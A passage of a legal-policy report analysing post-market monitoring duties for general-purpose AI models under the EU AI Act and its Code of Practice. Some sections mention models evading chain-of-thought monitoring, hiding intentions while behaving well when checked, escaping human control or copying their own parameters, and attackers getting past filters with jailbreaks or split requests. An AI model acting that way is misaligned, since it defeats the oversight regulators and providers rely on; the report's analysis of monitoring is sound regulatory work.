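The drafters also dropped a fallback duty. Under the March draft, a Signatory that could not get the information it needed from the listed methods had to use best efforts to get it from licensees, users and companies that built on the model. The final Code has only a general recital on the importance of such cooperation.

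One change, however, made the duty stricter. Under the March draft, Signatories had to consider suitable methods "such as" those listed, so a company could perhaps have complied by considering a different set. The final text refers to "the exemplary methods listed below", so a company has to consider each of the eleven, though it has more freedom in what it does afterwards.

The drafters' note is limited as evidence because it explains the March text, and the experts rewrote the provision in the four months before publication. But most of their changes gave companies more choice, so there is little reason to think they changed their minds about specific techniques.

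The rewriting also made the Code rely more on general wording. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code has less detail on risk assessment frameworks, relies more on general principles and leaves "a lack of clarity". The monitoring measures similarly lost the two specific duties and the fallback, so they depend more on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

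### The Commission's method of reading the Code

The European Commission's October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, is a useful guide to how officials might approach a dispute over Measure 3.5. It asks how to interpret the Commitment and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. To answer this it uses the three common methods of legal interpretation:

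- **Literal:** the ordinary meaning of the words
- **Systematic:** the surrounding text and related law
- **Teleological, or purposive:** what the provision is for

It also considers general principles of EU law, in particular proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a provision so that it has a practical effect. It compares the Commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

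Lawyers normally use these methods on legislation. Their use here suggests that the Commission expects a voluntary code's wording to have a definite meaning that careful reading can establish. The analysis covers only Commitment 8, so the application to Measure 3.5 below is this report's, not the Commission's.

The literal method favours companies, since no ordinary meaning of "examples" or "and/or" would oblige a Signatory to use a particular method.

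The systematic method mostly supports the same reading, because the Chapter uses stronger wording elsewhere that the drafters did not use in Measure 3.5. But it also links monitoring to the decisions that depend on it. Measure 4.2 requires Signatories to act when risks are no longer acceptable, and that duty would have little effect after release if a Signatory's monitoring could never produce evidence that risks had become unacceptable.

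The purposive method puts more pressure on companies. Under it, a company's monitoring fails if it can't help show whether a risk is still acceptable or whether the Model Report needs an update, no matter how many of the listed methods the company uses. Proportionality limits how much companies must do, since the effort should match the risk.

The principle of *effet utile* counts against letting a Signatory ignore the list and against requiring it to use all eleven methods. The first reading would give no effect to the instruction to take the methods into account, and the second would give none to the words "exemplary" and "and/or".

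Taken together, these methods support a fairly narrow duty. None of the eleven methods is compulsory for Signatories in general, but one of them becomes compulsory in effect for a particular model if all of the following are true:

- The company needs certain information to judge whether a risk is acceptable or whether its Model Report is out of date.
- The listed method would provide that information.
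- No other method open to the company would provide it about as well.
- The cost is reasonable given the size of the risk.

Monitoring hidden chains of thought is probably the example most likely to become an obligation. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable, partly because the model's reasoning shows no sign of plans to deceive its users. Only the company can see that reasoning. If it stops looking after release, it can't find out whether its argument still holds, and user feedback would not make up for this. The duty comes from the company's safety argument, so a company that relied on different evidence might not have it.

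Cases where only a public leaderboard would work are much harder to think of. Other methods could usually replace feedback forms and stakeholder dialogues too, although a company may use them anyway because they are cheap.

The AI Office could change this by publishing guidance, without amending the Code. Under recital (i), the Chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. If such guidance described what monitoring for cyber risk should involve, a Signatory would struggle to argue that less was appropriate.

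Some outside researchers want more uniform practice. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks. It also finds limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to emerging findings after release, and recommends ways to make assessments more comparable. The extent of this discretion strongly suggests that the Code does not prescribe the methods.

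### Four hard cases

#### A better method that is not on the list

Suppose a Signatory sells its model only to large businesses. Its contracts require these customers to analyse how their staff use the model and to report detailed findings to the Signatory every week. The Signatory uses none of the eleven methods, but learns more about misuse than it would from any of them.

This company has followed Measure 3.5 on either reading, provided it considered the listed methods first. The definition of "appropriate" expressly allows more innovative methods. Its method is unusual, so under Measure 10.1 the company should be able to justify the choice if the AI Office asks. Stronger evidence that the contracts work will make this easier.

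In practice, a company would struggle to use none of the listed examples, because Measure 9.1 requires it to review outside sources, which is close to the seventh example, watching public forums and social media.

#### Nothing but user feedback

Another Signatory monitors only through a feedback button in its chatbot. It seems to comply on a purely literal reading of "and/or".

User feedback alone is almost certainly not enough. Monitoring is part of the analysis of each systemic risk that a company has identified, so it has to be good enough for each of them. User feedback reveals little about cyber attacks, since attackers who get what they want from a model have no reason to report it. It may reveal even less about harmful manipulation, because the Code's description of that risk mentions people who are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it, and they can hardly report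 it.

The company's monitoring doesn't provide the information needed to answer the questions in Measure 3.5. That doesn't oblige the company to adopt any particular second method. It could add logging, outside research or something of its own design, as long as the combination covers the risks.

Feedback alone might be enough for a much weaker model with very little systemic risk. But a company would need a good argument for this, and few models covered by the Chapter are likely to qualify.

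#### A bug bounty dropped without a record

A third Signatory ran a bug bounty for a year and then ended it without recording why. Ending the bounty departed from Measure 3.5 only if the company's remaining monitoring is now inadequate. If the bounty was part of its Framework, the company should have updated the Framework and explained the change.

The missing record is a separate problem under Measure 10.1. Its seriousness depends on what the bounty was for. If the bounty was the company's main source of information about ways around the model's safeguards, ending it was surely a key decision. If it had produced only a handful of minor reports and the company had seven other methods, ending it probably wasn't. Signatories can compile their records from different places when the AI Office asks for them, so an email or the minutes of a meeting might be enough, but the reasons must have been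 recorded somewhere. Mätzler notes that the AI Office's first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests.

Bug bounties appear twice in the Chapter. Appendix 4.5 also lists competitive bug bounties as a way to test the security of the company's public-facing software, "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". This security measure falls under Measure 6.2, so a company that departs from it must achieve the same objective in another way and justify the alternative in its Model Report.

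Some companies may run a single bounty programme that rewards people both for breaking into the company's servers and for getting the model to explain how to make a weapon. A company that closes such a programme may have kept to Measure 3.5 but departed from Measure 6.2. Measure 6.2, the stricter rule, doesn't apply to every Signatory, because Commitment 6 exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download, and its duties end for any model once the company itself makes the parameters publicly available.

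#### A list that nobody looked at

The last Signatory has excellent monitoring. It analyses logs, reads hidden chains of thought and works with outside researchers, but its safety team designed all of this without consulting Measure 3.5.

Strictly speaking, the company must take the *methods* into account but does not have to read the list. If the team had considered bug bounties, incident forms and the other listed methods because other companies use them, it has arguably done what the Measure requires. Recital (i) supports a generous reading, since the purpose of the instruction is better monitoring, which the company already has.

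If the team never considered some of the methods, the company has departed from both the Measure and the matching duty in Measure 9.1. This may have done no harm, but the company cannot be sure until it has considered whether any of the missing methods would have produced new information. It could correct the departure within a day or two by going through the eleven methods and recording why it used or rejected each one.

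## Which listed methods Signatories say they use

The Code defines best practice as what providers accept as best, so a Signatory's duties may depend partly on what its competitors do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared industry practice with the Code's safety and security measures in the month the Code came out. The main company documents on monitoring are newer, and those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are detailed enough to compare method by method.

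### The companies' documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. OpenAI also uses it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. The company describes its monitoring on a voluntary commitments web page that it last updated on 23 July 2026.

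Google has no separate compliance framework, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google describes its monitoring in two more general documents: its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version dates from 17 April, and its February *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI.

There is less evidence about other Signatories. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, includes post-market monitoring in the company's risk management and commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year. This general commitment is not evidence for or against xAI's use of any particular one of the eleven methods.

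*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. The list includes Microsoft but not Mistral, which is also a Signatory. Mistral could still have given the AI Office a full Framework. The Code only commits Signatories to publish summaries "as necessary", according to the text on Zacherl's unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (2025).

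The table matches the companies' statements to the eleven methods. A company with a dash for a method may still use it and describe it elsewhere.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User feedback | Feedback and support tickets | Users can email safety concerns | Actively asks users for feedback |
| 2. Reporting channels, possibly anonymous | Employees can escalate concerns | Safety email address; anonymous channel for employees | User reporting |
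| 3. Incident forms | External reporting forms | Form for security vulnerabilities | – |
| 4. Bug bounties | Vulnerability disclosure programmes; no mention of payment | Bounties for security flaws and for flaws in its classifiers | A safeguard it may use |
| 5. Community evaluations and leaderboards | – | Initiative to fund evaluations by third parties | Leaderboard for factual accuracy |
| 6. Dialogue with affected stakeholders | May consult "other stakeholders" | Works with civil society on child safety and elections | Works with civil society, in general terms |
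| 7. Watching public sources | Reviews activity outside its platform | – | Social media and trusted partners |
| 8. Outside scientific study | May use outside evaluators and commissioned research | Free credits for researchers | Research awards for academics |
| 9. Logging and provenance | Automated monitoring; watermarks | Analysis of anonymised conversations | Analysis of logs; provenance signals in AI-generated output |
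| 10. Breaches of use restrictions | Reviews activity on its platform and investigates | Detects violations and acts against accounts | Looks for misuse of consumer products |
| 11. Hidden reasoning | Part of its risk tiers, but not a stated monitoring step | – | A possible safeguard for internal use |

### Feedback, usage data and misuse

Nearly all of these companies collect user feedback, analyse how people use their models, and look for breaches of their usage rules.

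OpenAI says it may learn of a possible safety incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket or reporting form, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. If it counts, they look for the root cause and decide whether OpenAI must report it. OpenAI also gives a serious incident as one example of a reason to update the Model Report, so this process serves both main purposes of monitoring under Measure 3.5.

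OpenAI relies on monitoring most heavily for harmful manipulation. It is still early in working out how to assess this risk, and writes that monitoring after release may address it better than tests before release. By the reasoning in the previous section, OpenAI would therefore find it hard to give up monitoring altogether. Victims of manipulation rarely report it, so OpenAI would need something like usage data or threat intelligence (information on the people and groups behind misuse) to find an influence operation.

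Google combines automated systems with human reviewers. It uses logs to identify "known and emerging user adoption patterns", which could reveal a use that nobody had tested for. But Google mentions looking for misuse only in its consumer products. Under Measure 3.5, monitoring should cover the model as a whole, and a business that connects to the model directly might use it differently.

Anthropic adjusts its usage policy and its classifiers (automated filters that flag harmful content) based on how people use its models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes proactive detection, user reports, and action against the accounts of people who break the rules. Under an earlier Anthropic plan for this detection, some classifiers would filter conversations as they happened, others would examine the model's answers more closely afterwards, and a further layer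 would look for jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards) that the filters had missed.

The Code's ninth example is privacy-preserving logging, and Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that this is possible at scale. Since February 2025, it has published six editions of an index of AI's economic effects, each based on millions of anonymised conversations. However, the index is about jobs, and a company looking for a few dangerous users needs to be able to trace a conversation back to an account.

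Much of this evidence has the same problem. Google monitors partly to improve its products, and Anthropic wrote its report on detection because of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. These companies would probably collect feedback and look for misuse without the Code. Their use of these methods shows that they find them useful, but not that they accept them as the best way to monitor systemic risk.

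### Bug bounties and researchers

The evidence on bug bounties is more mixed. Anthropic runs them through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Some cover ordinary security vulnerabilities and others cover the classifiers. The classifier bounties are closer to what Measure 3.5 is about, because someone who gets past a classifier may be able to get dangerous help from the model.

Google says it "may" develop safeguards such as bug bounties, account moderation, user verification and jailbreak fixes for a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds for misuse. This doesn't commit Google to running a bug bounty program.

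OpenAI mentions vulnerability disclosure programmes, which let outsiders report flaws, but does not mention bounties. It mentions the programmes in its section on securing its systems, so they would more naturally count towards the Code's security measures than towards monitoring.

A Signatory has to implement what it puts in its Framework, so wording like Google's matters. Anthropic's statement about its bounties is firmer, but it appears on a page about voluntary commitments. Anthropic could end the bounties without departing from its Framework, unless the Framework also includes them.

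All three companies support outside research. Anthropic gives researchers free credits to use its models, Google funds academics through research awards, and OpenAI may draw on outside evaluators and research it commissions. These programmes fit fairly well with the eighth example, which is supporting scientific study.

It is unclear whether the companies meet the separate duty in Measure 3.5 to give independent evaluators free access. Free credits are usually for the ordinary model, while the Measure also covers the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" expert input, including from independent evaluators, and its summary has no selection criteria for evaluators who want access after release. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from other outside groups, but describes this as part of the testing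 that accompanied the launch.

Anthropic addresses one of the evaluators' concerns by running external evaluations with a "zero data retention" setting where eligible, so that it doesn't store the content. This makes it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise not to train on evaluators' tests, but it also leaves those sessions out of the logs.

### Hidden reasoning

Monitoring hidden chains of thought is the listed method most likely to become compulsory for a particular model, but it is one of the methods companies mention least in their statements about released models. Google gives it as an example of a safeguard for risky internal uses of a model, to be added if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Measure 3.5 covers models on the market, so this is at most evidence that Google considers the technique useful.

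OpenAI mentions chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier partly by being able to evade this monitoring. In the third tier, the monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is escaping human control. These tiers suggest that OpenAI examines its models' reasoning, at least in tests, but its framework does not commit it to doing so after release.

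Monitoring a model's reasoning may also be getting less useful. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported this monitoring had become harder and less reliable in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model). OpenAI released the model anyway. It treated the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to act as intended) as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

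This affects the argument for an indirect duty, which depends on a company citing its model's reasoning as evidence of safety. A company that relies on alignment needs evidence that the model still behaves well in real use, but the model's reasoning is only one source of that evidence. The other sources are not obviously better, since a model that hides its intentions may also behave well whenever it expects someone to check.

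### Leaderboards and stakeholder dialogue

Public leaderboards for systemic risk are also rare. In November 2025 Google published the FACTS Leaderboard, which measures how accurately models answer several kinds of question. A high score is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyber attack. Google also designed the tests itself, whereas the Code's example is community-driven evaluations. Anthropic's initiative to fund third-party evaluations is closer to that example, though it does not involve a leaderboard.

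Contact with stakeholders is much more common but mostly vague. Anthropic works with civil society, industry and governments on topics such as child safety and elections. This could well bring in information about harm, but it falls short of the "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" in the Code. Fraud victims, for instance, are affected by misuse but don't belong to any of these groups.

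A Signatory that does not use either method is therefore like many others, and the AI Office could hardly say it is behind its competitors.

### Models that anyone can download

The practice of companies that keep their models on their own servers is a poor guide for a provider that publishes the parameters, because some of the methods then work only in part:

- **Logging and provenance (9).** The provider has logs only from its own service, if it runs one. Users who control the software can often remove watermarks.
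- **Breaches of use restrictions (10).** The provider can learn about these from victims, researchers or the press, but not by watching accounts.
- **Hidden reasoning (11).** The Code's example covers only models whose parameters are not publicly available, though a provider can still study the reasoning of its own copy.

Bug bounties still help providers find flaws in a model that people can download, but a fix does not reach copies already downloaded. Providers can also still collect user feedback, offer incident forms and monitor public forums. Outside research becomes easier because researchers can examine the model without asking for access.

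One company may need both kinds of monitoring. Google allows for releasing a model's parameters if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but its usual analysis of logs would not cover copies of the model that others run. A small provider that only publishes parameters has fewer methods available and probably fewer staff to make up for the missing ones.

### What the public documents leave out

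The absence of a method from these documents is weak evidence that a company does not use it. The AI Office receives the full Framework and Model Reports, while the public sees summaries, and a company may leave out monitoring details to keep attackers from learning how to avoid detection. Statements about the Code can be even less informative. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, discusses testing, outside experts and watermarks at length but hardly mentions monitoring after release.

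Reports also have gaps because of when they are written. A Signatory has to write its first Model Report before the model goes on the market, when it can describe its monitoring plans but has no results. Later updates should be more informative, if the Signatory publishes them.

Still, an omission can be worth asking about. OpenAI says it can skip a six-monthly update of the Model Report if the model's capabilities have not changed, but it does not mention propensities and affordances, which the Code also lists. The full Framework may well cover them, but the public cannot check this.

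Martino Lena argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements "while disclosing little", because the Code largely lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points, up to and including post-market monitoring, where companies make judgement calls, and that each company explain its choices at those points. Outsiders could then compare companies directly. They could see, for example, whether a company had rejected a bug bounty as a monitoring method or simply not mentioned it.

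A simpler improvement would be for companies to describe their monitoring in one place. METR (2025) has published a template framework with a separate chapter on post-market monitoring, which has sections on monitoring methods and independent external evaluators. OpenAI instead covers monitoring across its sections on risk analysis, safeguards and incidents.

### From common practice to expected practice

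The AI Office is more likely to expect a method that many Signatories use. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all collect user reports and look for misuse in their usage data, a Signatory with a similar product would struggle to argue that these methods are impractical or too expensive, and would need a good explanation for using neither.

The evidence of agreement is much weaker for bug bounties. Anthropic runs them, Google lists them as an option and OpenAI's summary does not mention them, so the documents don't show that providers agree that bounties are the best way to find flaws. The documents contain almost no evidence about leaderboards.

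A listed method would still be an example, not a rule, even if every Signatory used it, since a company could monitor equally well in another way. Three large companies are also a small sample, and they share a business model that makes logs easy to collect. Their practice is weak evidence of what is suitable for a provider without that access to logs.

The standard can also change quickly. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The AI Office is best placed to follow such changes because it can compare all the Signatories' unredacted Frameworks. If it found that most Signatories used a method that their public summaries left out, a company could face an expectation that it could not have learned about from its competitors' publications. Guidance from the AI Office would solve this problem.

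## What Article 55 requires of every provider

Article 55 of the AI Act, which also binds companies that have not signed the Code, does not mention post-market monitoring. A provider must therefore monitor its model after release only if it cannot meet Article 55's requirements without doing so.

### The four duties

The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 55(1). The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers of models with systemic risk to do four things:

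- **(a) Model evaluation.** They must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- **(b) Risk assessment and mitigation.** They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. The risks may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
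- **(c) Serious incidents.** They must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay".
- **(d) Cybersecurity.** They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not excuse its provider from any of these duties.

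The provisions are short, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act "relatively vague" on how to implement them. For instance, it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* restates the four duties but does not mention monitoring after release either.

Model evaluation is a weak basis for a duty to monitor, since a provider can run tests without looking at how anyone uses the model. Cybersecurity is a slightly better basis, because a company that has to prevent theft and unauthorised access presumably has to watch its own servers, although it would learn about intruders that way and not about customers. The cybersecurity recital also lists "circumvention of safety measures" as something to consider, which gives a provider some reason to find out which jailbreaks are in circulation. The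 argument for a duty to monitor rests mostly on risk assessment and serious incidents.

### Can a provider assess risk without monitoring?

The argument from point (b) rests on the provider's duty to assess and mitigate risks from the use of its model. Some of these risks become visible only once people use the model, so a provider that stops monitoring it at release cannot assess them or tell whether its safeguards still work.

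Point (b) does not contain the word "continuously", so a company could object that the duty ends at release and requires only one thorough assessment of the foreseeable risks before the model goes on the market.

A duty to assess risk that ended at release would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act's scope, so there would be hardly any time when the duty clearly applied. The Commission reads Article 2(8) less strictly. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle runs from the start of its main training run through its time on the market and in use, and providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout. The guidelines do not bind providers,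 and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The claim that some risks appear only in use is easier to defend. *Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and depend on factors such as misuse and the model's access to tools. The binding text also supports the claim, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by the model's reach and by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Before release, a provider can forecast the effects of public use but cannot observe them. An assessment after release that ignored the actual effects would leave out part of the definition.

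The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Laboratory tests may show that a model can write convincing propaganda, but not how many people are using it to do so.

The weakest step is from continuous assessment to monitoring. A provider could assess risk continuously without looking at its customers' conversations, by repeating its tests every few months, trying newly published jailbreaks and reading outside research on its model. The European Commission's guidelines leave room for this. They allow a combination of ongoing measures and more thorough ones at intervals and before key decisions, provided that the measures are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and they don't name monitoring as one of these measures.

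This objection is a good argument that Article 55 does not always require logs. It is a much weaker argument that a provider need not monitor at all, because a company can only test new jailbreaks if it keeps up with what people outside the company have discovered. The Code's examples of post-market monitoring include following public forums and outside research. Which sources a provider has to check is still disputed, and for some risks public sources and repeated tests will not be enough.

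The duty to mitigate also continues after release. Suppose a company relies on a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, and six months later someone finds a wording that gets past it. The company mitigated the risk at release but no longer does. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must continue to assess and mitigate.

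### How much weight the recitals can bear

The Act comes closest to an explicit statement in recital 114, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers of models with systemic risk "should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example by "implementing post-market monitoring". The other examples are risk-management policies, appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle and cooperation with other companies in the value chain.

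Recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring only as an example, roughly as Measure 3.5 mentions bug bounties. Recital 155, on high-risk AI systems, is much firmer, stating that "all providers should have a post-market monitoring system in place" (Springlex, 2024).

Recitals also have limited legal force. They "do not bind on their own", according to the information page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. A court could therefore use recital 114 to decide what "assess and mitigate" means, since the phrase is open-ended and the recital doesn't contradict it. It could hardly use the recital to create a separate duty to run a monitoring programme, because Article 55 contains no such duty.

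In the recital, "continuously" comes before "for example", so the lawmakers expected continuous assessment and gave the means as illustrations. The Commission's guidelines blur this slightly by quoting the recital's words about measures along the entire lifecycle without "for example", which turns an illustration into something that providers "are expected to" do. A provider in a dispute could fairly point this out, but it would still have to address the word "continuously".

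The European Commission's *Recital 115* mentions the model's lifecycle only in connection with cybersecurity, and even there adds the qualification "if appropriate". A duty to protect servers for as long as the model exists doesn't require a company to study how people use the model.

### What "keep track of" means

The argument from point (c) is that a provider cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. But this is true of every reporting duty, and many such duties begin only when a company learns of something. Under Article 73, for example, the deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems start when the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

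On a narrow reading, keeping track of incidents means recording and following up those that come to the provider's attention. In Recital 115, the model causes a serious incident and the provider then keeps track of "the incident". This wording gives the narrow reading some support because it sounds more like following a known event than searching for unknown ones.

The same sentence in the recital also weakens the narrow reading. The duty arises when the model causes an incident, whether or not the provider has found out about it, and the provider is to act "without undue delay". A provider that deliberately avoids finding out about incidents will struggle to do that. Point (c) also weakens the narrow reading, because it lists "document" separately from keeping track. If keeping track only meant writing things down, one of the two would be redundant. A defender of the narrow reading could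 reasonably reply that keeping track means following an incident as it develops.

A bigger problem is that the narrow reading gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A company with no monitoring would be in full compliance and have far fewer incidents to report than a company with good monitoring.

Many incidents also happen where the provider would not ordinarily see them. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, but the European Commission applies the same list of harms to models and includes incidents that lead to those harms "indirectly". If a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, the harm occurs on a network unconnected to the provider, and the hospital may not know that a model was involved. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cases where a model copies its own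 parameters out of the provider's control.

Official documents have done little to clarify what "keep track of" means. The European Commission (2025) expressly excluded model providers' duty from its draft guidance on Article 73, then published a reporting template for those providers on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c).

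*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, attributes to the Commission the view that providers must continuously track relevant information before any serious incident occurs. That view seems to come from the Code rather than the Act. It closely matches the Code's recital on how easily such information is lost, and the contents of the template follow the Code's Commitment 9. The view therefore shows what the Commission would like to receive, but is weaker evidence of what the Act requires of a provider that never signed the Code.

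Point (c) is probably best read as requiring a provider to have a way to receive incident reports and not to ignore obvious sources, such as news coverage of an attack in which someone used its model. On that reading, point (c) alone doesn't oblige the provider to search every conversation for signs of harm. Point (c) also covers only serious incidents, so a near miss or a gradual change in how people use the model matters only for the risk assessment under point (b).

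### The comparison with high-risk AI systems

Article 72 is the best argument against an implied duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system, and it does so in plain words. The amended Act treats the two groups as follows:

| | High-risk AI systems (Articles 72 and 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Providers must establish and document a system | Not mentioned |
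| Written monitoring plan | Compulsory, as part of the technical documentation | Not mentioned |
| Gathering data | "Actively and systematically", throughout the system's lifetime | Not specified |
| Purpose | Checking continued compliance with the Act's requirements for such systems | Assessing and mitigating systemic risk |
| Serious incidents | Report them | Keep track of, document and report them |
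| Time limit for reports | 15 days at most; 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |

The lawmakers may have left models out of the monitoring duty on purpose. They knew how to write such a duty, and their definition of a "post-market monitoring system" in Article 3(25) covers only providers of AI systems. They also left Article 55(1) unchanged in July 2026, when they amended Article 72 to replace a binding template for the monitoring plan with guidance that the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

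However, Recital 114 makes it hard to believe that the lawmakers wanted no monitoring of models. It would be odd to recommend monitoring in the explanation of a law after deciding that the law should not call for it. A more ordinary explanation for the difference is that monitoring under Article 72 checks a system against a fixed set of requirements elsewhere in the Act. No such set exists for models, so the lawmakers could not simply have extended Article 72 to cover them.

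The other inference is that the lawmakers left the detail to codes and standards. Article 56 supports this directly. Codes of practice are to cover the obligations in Article 55, including the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, and are to take account of how such risks emerge along the value chain. The Commission could have laid down common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, so the lawmakers evidently expected Article 55 to need more detail.

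The Act sets time limits in days for reporting incidents with high-risk systems, but not with models. The Code sets limits for models, which according to act legal include the same 15, 10 and two days, plus five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Monitoring seems to follow the same pattern, with the specifics for systems in the Act and those for models in the Code.

This second inference is more convincing, but the inclusion of monitoring in the Code does not prove that Article 55 requires it. A code can fill in the details of a duty only if the duty exists, and Article 56 asks for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in the Act, so a code may well contain more than the Act requires. The chairs who led the drafting say in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Safety and Security Chapter specifies "a way of complying" with the duties for models with systemic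 risk, which implies that there are other ways.

A provider of a high-risk system breaches Article 72 if it has no monitoring plan, even if it has missed nothing. Article 55 does not mention such a plan, so a model provider breaches it only if its assessment, safeguards or incident tracking is inadequate. The provider could comply without a written plan or a monitoring department, as long as it learned what it needed to know to carry out those duties.

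Even an express monitoring duty would not have made any of the Code's eleven methods compulsory. Article 72, which sets the express duty for high-risk systems, refers to data from the companies that use a system or from "other sources", and doesn't specify feedback forms, bug bounties or any other method on the Code's list. The implied duty for models is unlikely to be stricter about methods.

### Which methods could become unavoidable

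Article 55 thus requires certain results but largely leaves the methods to the provider. The provider must keep its view of the risks up to date while people use the model, keep its safeguards working, and promptly report serious incidents to the AI Office. It has to use a particular method only if it needs information for one of these purposes and cannot get it another way. This is close to the Code's test for "appropriate" monitoring, but it also applies to companies that have not signed the Code.

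Of the possible monitoring measures, log analysis is the one Article 55 is most likely to require for a model that runs on the provider's own servers. Attackers could split a cyber attack into hundreds of small requests, each of which looks like ordinary programming. The victims wouldn't know that a model played a part, nobody would mention it on a forum, and testing the filter with any single request would find nothing wrong. The pattern would be visible only in the provider's own records. If the model is good enough at hacking for this to be a systemic risk, it is hard to see how the provider could assess or mitigate that risk without some analysis of usage.

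The provider could still choose what to analyse and how long to keep its logs, and EU data protection law still applies. The provider might also need fewer logs if it offered the most dangerous capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked.

The July 2026 amendments contain a similar idea in their ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, which applies if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that for providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, safeguards "could include" tracking misuse and offering ways to report it. Corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source. The recital does not directly bear on Article 55, and "could" is permissive, but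 it suggests that the lawmakers expect more observation from a company that can see how its system is used.

A provider whose model anyone can download cannot rely on logs. None of the other methods is compulsory by itself, but a provider that used none of them would know almost nothing about its model after release. Monitoring public forums and known malware is probably the method it needs most, because it doesn't depend on anyone contacting the company.

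Every provider also needs some way for outsiders to tell it about a serious incident. This brings the Act close to the Code's second and third examples, reporting channels and incident forms, though the Act does not require a form. A monitored email address may be enough for a small provider.

If a provider's case for its model's safety depends on the model's hidden chains of thought, monitoring them could become unavoidable under the Act, as under the Code. A provider that does not follow the Code also has to make such a case, because it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

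As under the Code, user feedback, stakeholder dialogues and leaderboards are easier to replace. Bug bounties usually are too. A bounty would be unavoidable only if outsiders could find dangerous flaws that the company's own testers could not, and would disclose them only for a reward. Such flaws may exist, but the AI Office would struggle to prove it in advance.

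## What signing the Code changes in law

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act's requirements stay the same. A company that follows the Code can point to a text the Commission has already assessed as adequate. Any other company has to convince the Commission that a different approach is good enough.

### Three routes to showing compliance

Article 55(2), which the European Union left unchanged in July 2026, gives providers of models with systemic risk three routes:

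- They "may rely on" a code of practice, but only "until a harmonised standard is published".
- Once there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), they can follow that.
- If they do neither, they "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

No provider has to follow the Code, then, but one that doesn't has a legal duty to explain itself.

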